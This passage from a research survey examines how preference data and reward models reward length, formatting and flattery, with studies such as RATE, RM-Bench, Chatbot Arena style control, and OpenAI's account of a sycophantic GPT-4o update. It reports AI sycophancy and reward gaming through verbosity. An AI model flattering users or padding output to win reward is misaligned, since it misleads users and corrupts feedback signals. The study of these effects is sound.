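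Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 usually prefers these formats more strongly, but the judge is not the only difference between the collections. In AlpacaEval, one of the two responses always comes from GPT-4. If GPT-4 writes longer and better responses than the weaker models on the leaderboard, chosen responses will be longer even if length doesn't affect the judge's choices. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 was also the judge, the length gap between chosen and rejected responses is smaller than in the human votes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that formatting had less influence there because the instructions asked for separate ratings of helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following.

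### How few biased pairs are enough

A modest imbalance in the data can produce a consistent preference in a reward model. To find out how little biased data this takes, Zhang and colleagues started with UltraFeedback pairs that had clearly different quality ratings and removed every example containing bold text or lists. They then added a small number of pairs whose responses differed only in format, and always marked the formatted response as chosen. After training a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, they measured how often it preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs of the same kind, where 50% would indicate no preference.

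| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The starting data contained at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is about 100 pairs and 0.70% is about 500. With 200 test pairs, each rate has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points. The first increase for bold could therefore be due to chance, but the first increase for lists is far too large to be.

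So few pairs were enough partly because each added pair had only one difference, and the remaining data, unlike ordinary data, had no pairs in which a formatted response lost. The test also measures only the direction of the preference, not its strength, since even a tiny weight on lists determines the choice between two otherwise identical responses.

Counterexamples did not prevent the bias, however. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback without any changes, it preferred bold text in 89.0% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. Deleting all pairs with either format lowered the rates to 49.0% and 52.5%, but it removed 57% of the data, and accuracy on the difficult chat comparisons in RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Training a separate output to absorb the effect of formatting worked better, with rates of 50.5% and 53.0% and accuracy of 72.8%.

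Language models trained against these rewards also used more formatting. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues ranked a model's own responses with four reward models and used the best and worst for DPO. All four resulting policies produced more bold text and lists than the original model, including the one whose reward model had learned from data without either. In another experiment, they ran DPO in rounds, with new responses for each round. The first round used 20,000 prompts and left the policy about as biased as one trained on 60,000 prompts in a single round. Later rounds made it more biased.

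### Regressions on human choices

Averages treat each attribute separately. A regression includes several at once and estimates what each adds when the others stay the same. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used one to test whether human feedback rewards sycophancy, the tendency to seek a user's approval in unwanted ways. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic, and asked GPT-4 to compare the two responses on 23 attributes, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted

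$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of attribute $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. The coefficients $\alpha_i$ had a prior centred on zero, which tends to shrink the estimates.

No attribute changed the probability of a preference by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive attributes, though not always the top one, and truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred. On held-out pairs, the regression predicted the preferred response 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data, though the two may have relied on different attributes.

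"All else equal" in this study means that the other 22 labels are equal. Length or tone may also have influenced GPT-4 when it judged which response was more truthful. Sharma and colleagues found it hard to separate two of their labels, one for agreement with beliefs the user had stated and one for agreement with beliefs the user had implied. The two labels' estimated effects were correlated, so the paper reports only the combined effect.

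A positive coefficient in the data did not necessarily lead to a more sycophantic model. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 responses to a prompt and kept the one that scored highest under the preference model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. This made two forms of sycophancy less frequent. Two forms became more frequent during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage.

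Later studies attribute less sycophancy to the preference labels. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) considers whether the user's claim is valid. In HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes and the Community Alignment dataset, preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average, and the largest gaps often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures how strongly training examples align with a direction inside the model that corresponds to sycophancy. By this measure, preference data were not consistently more sycophantic than the example responses that developers use in the preceding stage of training.

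### Discovering attributes without a list

Sharma and colleagues could only find effects for the attributes they had thought to label. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, look for attributes automatically. For each pair, they convert both responses to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small neural network learns to rebuild its input from a few active features, which people can often interpret. Theirs has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model describes each feature from examples, and the researchers keep only descriptions that also fit other pairs.

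For each remaining feature $z_j$ they fit

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\Delta\ell\big)$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in word count. They control for length because earlier work by Singhal and colleagues had found that it predicts preferences in many datasets. They report the result as a change in win rate, the predicted share of comparisons that a response wins, when it has the feature. The analysis covers seven datasets and leaves out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions.

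| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19% | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31% | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Actionable steps instead of abstract advice | +17% | 15% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34% | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% | 23% |
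| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7% | 10% |

The features predict choices less well than a reward model, but they capture much of the same information. Movva and colleagues measure prediction by AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that A won than to one that B won. The features reach 0.672 on average and a fine-tuned reward model reaches 0.766, while guessing gives 0.5. In Community Alignment, where some annotators explained their choices, at least one active feature matched the explanation in 60.4% of pairs, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

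Because each regression contains only one feature and length, the 19% for Arena formatting may include the effect of anything else that tends to come with headings and lists. The sustainability result is a clearer case of confounding. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was not relevant to the prompts. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalize sustainability where it is relevant.

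Some effects reflect what annotators wanted, although a developer may not want to reward it. Arena users voted against refusals even when the other response was unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, with no measurable loss in other abilities.

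The researchers also find that annotators disagree about style. In Community Alignment, responses written in paragraphs had a win rate 48% lower than those in bulleted lists, but they estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. A single coefficient for a mixture of datasets would average over these differences.

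An automatically discovered attribute may still combine several properties. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) uses another method to find 50 features for a linear preference model. For the Reddit data, one of the ten largest coefficients, 0.170, belongs to "is longer and more detailed", which combines length with the content that might justify it.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's operators use the votes to rank models, so a taste for long or heavily formatted responses affects the leaderboard as well as any model trained on the data. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), written by the group that then ran the site, introduced a correction called style control. The ordinary ranking is a Bradley–Terry regression in which each model has one score, whatever it wrote in a particular comparison. Style control adds terms for the differences in style:

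$$(\hat\beta,\hat\gamma) = \arg\min_{\beta,\gamma}\; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{CE}\big(\sigma(X_i^{\top}\beta + Z_i^{\top}\gamma),\; Y_i\big)$$

In comparison $i$, $X_i$ has a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all others, and $Y_i$ is 1 if the left model won. CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the predicted probability of the actual outcome is low. $\beta$ contains the models' scores, $Z_i$ contains the style differences, and $\gamma$ contains their coefficients. The predicted probability that A beats B is therefore $\sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + Z^{\top}\gamma)$, and the new leaderboard ranks models by $\beta$ alone.

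LMSYS used four style features: length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists in Markdown, a simple formatting notation. Each difference is relative to the total,

$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

and then normalized so that the coefficients are comparable. Responses of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this scale before normalization, while 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

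| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest coefficient. If the normalization gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, a response that is one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of comparisons between equally strong models. Several models changed rank considerably:

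| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

On a subset of hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th. With both controls, Llama 3.1 405B kept its overall rank and moved only from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts, although LMSYS writes that it rose substantially. A model's shift depends on the coefficients and on how far its style differs from that of its competitors, which is why controlling for Markdown moved Claude 3 Opus further than controlling for length.

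LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to control for the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. The site, now called Arena, announced plans to include these controls in every category of the leaderboard. Other leaderboards have adopted similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a public ranking that controls for length, Markdown and the time a response takes to load.

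### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's developers had already used a similar regression for a benchmark in which GPT-4 is the judge. The original version reported the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred a model's response to the baseline response, and developers could raise that percentage by making responses longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a corrected win rate. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, it comes from a separate logistic regression for each model, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the instruction. In notation close to that for Chatbot Arena,

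$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\ell_m(x)-\ell_b(x)}{s_m} + \psi_m h_x\Big)$$

where $m$ is the model, $b$ the baseline, $\theta_m$ the model's strength relative to the baseline, $\ell$ a response's length, $s_m$ the standard deviation of the length differences and $h_x$ the difficulty of instruction $x$. The coefficients $\phi_m$ and $\psi_m$ give the influence of length and difficulty. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so a response that is already much longer gains little from further length. To obtain the corrected win rate, one sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

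The corrected number estimates how often the model would win if both responses were always the same length. When a model's responses are nearly always much longer than the baseline's, few comparisons involve responses of similar length, so the estimate depends heavily on the form of the regression.

Correcting AlpacaEval for length raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, according to *RainbowPO*. This is good evidence that GPT-4 rewarded length more than Arena voters did. The higher correlation can't show that the corrected score measures quality alone, because Arena voters also tended to choose longer responses and the Arena ranking did not yet control for length.

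### Two releases in April 2025

In April 2025, Meta introduced Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on the Arena leaderboard for an "experimental chat version". LMArena then stated that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes both statements. LMArena changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. According to The Decoder (2025), the model's responses in these comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. AINews reports that the unmodified public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two versions differed by a whole course of additional training, so the gap in their rankings does not show how much length or emoticons contributed.

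The other case involves feedback from product users. On April 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training and had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Each rating applies to a single response rather than a pair, but like a preference label, it doesn't show whether the user liked the response's accuracy or its flattery.

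*The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that the new signal weakened the influence of other reward models. Some testers had found the model slightly off, but users had rated it well in trials comparing the two versions, and OpenAI released it. Those trials were a weak check on this problem because flattery that earned a thumbs-up in training could also earn a good rating in the trials. This account is OpenAI's own diagnosis and does not separate the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of other changes.

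### What a coefficient on length contains

None of these regressions can determine how much people like length itself. Suppose that voters choose response A with probability $\sigma(a\,\Delta\ell + c\,\Delta u)$, where $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length and $\Delta u$ is a difference in useful content that nobody has measured. Suppose also that content tends to increase with length, so that $\Delta u = k\,\Delta\ell$ plus unrelated variation. If the effects are small, a regression that includes only length finds a coefficient of about

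$$a + c\,k$$

A coefficient of 0.25, close to the one on Chatbot Arena, fits three kinds of voters equally well, and more votes would not distinguish them. The voters could like length and ignore content ($a = 0.25$, $c = 0$), care only about content ($a = 0$, $c = 0.5$, $k = 0.5$), or slightly dislike length but value the content that comes with it ($a = -0.05$, $c = 0.6$, $k = 0.5$).

Style control accounts for differences in quality between models, since each model has its own score. If a model is both better and wordier than its competitors, the regression can attribute some of its wins to that score rather than to length. But a model may also write more on the prompts where it has more to contribute, and the regression will then attribute some of the effect of that content to length. LMSYS gives the example of a written-out chain of reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and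 better. If the length coefficient is too high for this reason, the corrected leaderboard penalizes models that write long responses with good reason.

The Arena coefficients depend on which attributes the regression includes. The coefficient on lists was 0.111 when the regression contained only Markdown features and 0.031 when it also included length. Most of the apparent preference for lists was therefore associated with length, and adding a good measure of content might similarly reduce the coefficient on length.

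The combined coefficient may be enough to predict what a reward model will learn, but a developer who wants to correct for length needs a separate estimate of $a$. LMSYS describes its analysis as observational and hopes to run randomized trials of length and Markdown, which would randomly assign the style voters see, regardless of the response's content.

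## Tests that change one attribute and rescore the response

Researchers cannot use a regression on votes to determine whether people like long responses or the content that comes with them. They can test a reward model more directly because it can score any text they give it. They change one attribute of a response, score both versions and attribute the difference in scores to the edit.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly presents the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition, and a reward model gave it 4.48. The second replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. The third keeps the error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, which raised the score by 0.19, to 4.66.

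Over many prompts, researchers want to know the average effect of the attribute,

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y(1)) - R(x, y(0))\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, and $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are two versions of a response that are identical except that only the first has the attribute. The method depends on that "identical". Swapping one word comes close, but nobody can make a response longer without putting something in the extra space, or warmer without rephrasing it. Researchers usually ask a language model to do the rewriting and to change nothing else, and it usually changes other things too.

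### Rewriting twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show how much such side effects can distort the result. They tested whether starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it presumably does not. One review started with "It" and was full of typos. When they asked GPT-4o to make it start with a consonant, GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would make an initial vowel appear to lower the score by two points. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the rewrite so that it started with a vowel again. The typos stayed corrected and the score remained −5.6, so the two rewrites showed no difference, as expected.

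RATE therefore never scores the original. If $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ is a rewrite of $y$ that has the attribute when $w=1$ and lacks it when $w=0$, the estimated effect for one response is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute}\\ R(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

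and the average over all responses estimates the ATE.

Suppose that a warm tone adds 0.5 to the score, and that the rewriter always fixes the clumsy grammar in the originals, which adds 2.

| Original | Score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Estimate from one rewrite | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 3.0 | Warm, 5.5 | Cold, 5.0 | 5.5 − 3.0 = 2.5 | 5.5 − 5.0 = 0.5 |
| Warm | 3.5 | Cold, 5.0 | Warm, 5.5 | 3.5 − 5.0 = −1.5 | 5.5 − 5.0 = 0.5 |

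The estimate from one rewrite is too high for cold originals and too low for warm ones. The errors would cancel if there were equal numbers of both, and the average would be 0.5 even without the second rewrite. They do not cancel if the dataset has more of one kind or if, as with the film reviews, one group has more mistakes to fix.

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their contribution to the score must simply add to that of the attribute. The same example shows what happens otherwise:

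- Suppose that the rewriter adds a useful tip worth 0.8 whenever it makes a response warmer, and removes it whenever it makes one colder. The warm rewrite now scores 6.3 and the cold one 5.0, so RATE reports 1.3 instead of 0.5.
- Suppose that the second rewrite improves the grammar as much again as the first. For a cold original, the scores are 5.5 and then 7.0, and RATE reports −1.5. For a warm original it reports 2.5. These errors are as large as those from a single rewrite, with the signs reversed.
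- Suppose that warmth adds 0.5 to clumsy text but only 0.1 to polished text. RATE reports 0.1, which is correct for the rewrites and wrong for the originals.

Samples in the paper's appendix show these problems occurring in practice. One response listed potatoes, tomatoes and other vegetables as popular choices. When asked to make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o called them unpopular, which changed a factual claim along with the tone. A second rewrite cannot cancel that change, because the claim changes whenever the sentiment does. In another sample, GPT-4o was asked to make a request for clarification about "task rabbit" more positive, but it explained what the service does instead. RATE can handle this change because the explanation remained after the second rewrite.

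In the full vowel experiment, Reber and colleagues put typos into a growing share of the words in reviews that start with a vowel. The naive estimate, which compares the average scores of responses with and without the attribute, became increasingly negative, and so did the estimate from one rewrite. RATE stayed near zero. They also estimated the effect of length on a sentiment classifier while raising the proportion of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%. Only the naive estimate was badly wrong in this test. The estimate from one rewrite drifted only slightly below zero, so the second rewrite sometimes adds little.

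For several leading reward models, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length than the naive comparison did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. The naive comparison has the same weakness as the regressions on votes. One of the models came from a project to remove biases, including length bias, from another. By RATE's estimate, it had improved less on length than it seemed to, and it may have started to penalize complexity.

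### Comparing the scorer with people

A nonzero effect shows that the score responds to the attribute, but people may respond to it too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues therefore gave the same edited pairs to reward models and human judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). They tested five attributes common in language model output: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (touching on many aspects of a topic without detail on any).

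For length, structure and jargon, they took 100 single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness test used 100 questions about research on language processing, 78 of them written by people. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to amplify the attribute, and then rewrote the result to take the attribute out again. As in RATE, the two rewrites form the pair. (The appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing lists should be. This is probably a copying error, but if the team really used it, some of the structure pairs may contain two lists.)

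Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowd workers judged four of the attributes. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions needed expertise, and they could probably tell which response was meant to be the vague one.

All four reward models were trained on the Skywork collection of preference pairs. On average, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, but the figure varies greatly by attribute. The models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They showed no overall preference for jargon, choosing the version with more of it 47.5% of the time, but people chose that version only 20.9% of the time.

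On both jargon and vagueness, reward models and people disagreed on more than half of the pairs. If the models had picked the jargon version in a random 47.5% of pairs, they would have disagreed with people on about 49%. Their actual choices were therefore no closer to human judgement than random ones.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge the pairs directly. These models chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of cases, while people chose it in about 50%. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

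To find the source of these preferences, the team examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. Annotators had chosen the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. In the edited pairs, the presence of an attribute correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training turns small imbalances in the data into stronger preferences. That is plausible, but all four models learned from the same collection, so the study includes no model trained on data without the imbalance. Jargon in the training pairs may also have accompanied real expertise, whereas the edits added jargon without adding expertise.

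### The repair and what it changed

The same paper tries to correct the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation. The team took training pairs in which neither response had the attribute and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, leaving the chosen response and the preference label unchanged. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per attribute, added 250 ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs for structure and jargon, and trained the existing reward models further on the result.

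Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often the models and people chose the attribute fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The next table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Attribute | Change in how often models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
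|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Disagreement clearly fell only for vagueness and jargon, and the researchers themselves provided the human judgements on vagueness. The models had not been choosing structured or sycophantic responses more often than people did, so training them to choose these responses less often moved them away from human preferences.

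Even the improvement on jargon may not mean that the models learned when jargon is out of place. Random choices would disagree with people on about 49% of pairs at the old rate of choosing jargon and about 34% at the new one, a fall of 15 points. The team measured a fall of 17. For length, the lower rate alone would account for a fall of 5 points, and the team measured 3.4. The repair seems to have taught the models to choose these attributes less often, without making them much better at telling which responses people would like. The added pairs should teach models to avoid the attribute, since it is always in the rejected response.

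Combining the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness worked about as well as treating each separately. The rate for length fell to 45.2% and the rate for jargon to just over 23%, while the RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

### Crossing correctness with style

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench to test whether reward models notice errors when style points the other way. For each of 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, they collected one acceptable and one unacceptable response. In chat, for instance, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a version with factual errors, and people checked both. Each response then appears in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Three versions of the right response against three of the wrong one give nine comparisons:

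- Easy comparisons, in which the right response has the more elaborate style.
- Normal comparisons, in which both have the same style.
- Hard comparisons, in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

A reward model whose scores don't depend on style should be equally accurate on all three kinds of comparison. One that scores only style, and gives more elaborate responses higher scores, would get every Easy comparison right and every Hard one wrong.

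| Reward model (2024) | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest overall average of nearly 40 models but did worse than guessing on the Hard comparisons. SOLAR did best when the right response was the plainer one, so its preference was the opposite of Skywork's.

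In this benchmark, "style" includes length and level of detail. GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarizing the detailed ones, which cut correct chat responses from an average of 351 tokens to 40 and must have removed most of the detail. A Hard comparison can therefore set a short correct answer against a wrong one that gives far more information. The Normal category doesn't fully control for length either, since the detailed plain-text responses in chat average 406 tokens when wrong and 351 when right.

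Newly trained models show the same pattern. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on Skywork data. Its accuracy was 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. They then estimated how extra weight on each training pair would affect performance on each category, reweighted the pairs to favour Hard at the expense of Easy, and trained again. Hard accuracy rose to 56.6%, Easy fell to 73.6% and Normal was nearly unchanged at 69.1%. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) likewise reports that existing corrections consistently lowered Easy accuracy while raising Hard accuracy.

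If a reward model was getting some Easy comparisons right only because of style, it should lose those once it stops using style, so the loss on Easy comparisons is not necessarily a defect. The nearly constant Normal accuracy suggests that the reweighted model relied less on style but was no better at judging content. The researchers used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so the size of the improvement there is not an independent check.

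*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average Hard accuracy of 52.5% for five reward models. Two of them, RM-Mistral-7B and InternLM2-7B, scored 44.6% and 58.3%, but the same models scored 34.9% and 45.1% in the original 2024 study. The two papers therefore probably select or average the comparisons differently, so the 52.5% average may not reflect progress since 2024. Within the new paper, further training on pairs with one edited attribute added an average of only 2.0 points, and individual models ranged from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 7.1.

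Efforts to remove a preference for length can also go too far. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, compared incorrect answers to school mathematics problems with correct ones averaging 171 words, and then with longer versions of the same correct answers, averaging 477 words. An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was long. Several leading newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for verbosity, picked it less often when it was long.

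Fein and colleagues tested hedging without a rewriter by putting a fixed phrase, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", before an otherwise unchanged answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained the hedge. This edit changes almost nothing else, but few attributes can be changed by adding a fixed phrase.

All these tests start with an attribute that somebody thought of. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to propose candidate biases and refine them repeatedly. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured responses with redundant spacing, a bias few people would have thought to test for.

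### Taking away the image

Some reward models score answers to questions about images. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models need the image by removing it during training, during testing or both. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs from three datasets.

| Image in training | Image in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
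| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

A model that never saw an image scored only 1.2 points lower on average. In POVID, the text alone is nearly always enough to identify the rejected response. The dataset's makers produced the rejected responses by inserting invented details into good answers. Li and colleagues found that these details were often irrelevant to the question, so a model can learn to reject irrelevant description without checking whether it is true. Length explains little of this, because text-only accuracy fell only slightly when they balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses.

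Removing an input avoids imperfect rewrites and can reveal shortcuts that nobody has named, but it does not identify what those shortcuts are. It also cannot show that a model ignores the image when one is provided, since the text and the image may support the same choice.

Performance on other datasets is better evidence of that. Models trained with images averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the other two. Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set by whether a text-only model got the pair right. The model with images was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. Some of those pairs may be difficult for both models, so the gap probably overstates the influence of text shortcuts. When the researchers gave more weight in training to pairs that a text-only model got wrong, average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets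 rose from 68.1% to 78.5%.

### From the score to the policy

An attribute that raises the score will not necessarily become common in a policy trained on that score. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their estimates and a trained model's behaviour is unclear. One reason is that the attribute's frequency after training depends on how often the reference model already produces it. As explained earlier, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose that an attribute adds 0.5 to the score, $\beta$ is 0.1, and responses with and without the attribute are otherwise equally good. The best policy then multiplies the reference model's odds of producing the attribute by $e^5 \approx 148$. If 20% of the reference model's responses have the attribute, about 97% of the policy's will. If only one in 10,000 has it, the share rises to about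 1.5%.

This calculation needs the size of the effect, which the preference rates in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* do not give.

Direct evidence about policies is limited. In *RM-Bench*, Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies that other researchers had trained using them. Reward models with higher Hard accuracy in chat tended to produce policies whose benchmark results depended less on style. Across mathematics, code and safety tasks, RM-Bench accuracy had a correlation of 0.55 with policy performance (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. Four reward models are too few to establish a relationship, and the models also had different training data, which could have affected the policies in other ways.

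The *BiasReducer* experiments come closer to isolating the cause. Liu and colleagues altered only the last layer of a reward model, to make its score depend less on attributes such as length and sycophancy. They then used the original and altered versions to train the same two small language models. The models trained with the altered version were less sycophantic and less needlessly verbose, and their responses were of comparable quality. Claude Sonnet 5 made all of these judgements, so they may reflect its stylistic biases.

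## Training experiments on response length

Language models tend to write longer responses after training on preferences. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated how much of the apparent improvement comes from the extra length. They further trained instruction-following versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and repeated the experiment on three preference datasets.

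| Dataset | What decides the label | Pairs | Longer response chosen | Average tokens before PPO | Average tokens after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human judgements of long answers to questions | 19,600 | 55.7% | 100 | 230 |
| Stack | Upvotes on technical StackExchange answers | 100,000 | 59.6% | 203 | 257 |
| RLCD | The instruction under which a model wrote each response | 40,000 | 63.1% | 59 | 94 |

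A language model wrote both responses in each RLCD pair. It wrote one of them with an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and that response counts as rejected without anyone having judged the pair.

WebGPT has the weakest length imbalance, but its policy's responses more than doubled in length. The share of pairs in which the longer response was preferred is therefore a poor guide to how much longer a policy's responses will become. Stack responses had less room to grow because they started close to the length limit.

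To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues grouped responses by length in 20-token ranges. They calculated the difference in average reward before and after PPO within each group, then averaged these differences over all groups. The result estimates how much the reward rose at equal length. This increase was 2.0% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, 27.2% on RLCD and 53.4% on Stack. The rest of the gain came from a shift to longer responses.

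On WebGPT and Stack, few responses from before and after PPO had similar lengths, so those two estimates are uncertain. The team therefore repeated the analysis with a larger Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which kept the policy closer to its starting point. This gave shares of 15.1% for WebGPT, 19.1% for RLCD and 56.5% for Stack. These figures describe what raised the reward model's scores. A longer response may have earned some of its extra reward through its additional content, which comparing responses of equal length cannot reveal.

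### Length as the only reward

The team also replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores what a response says:

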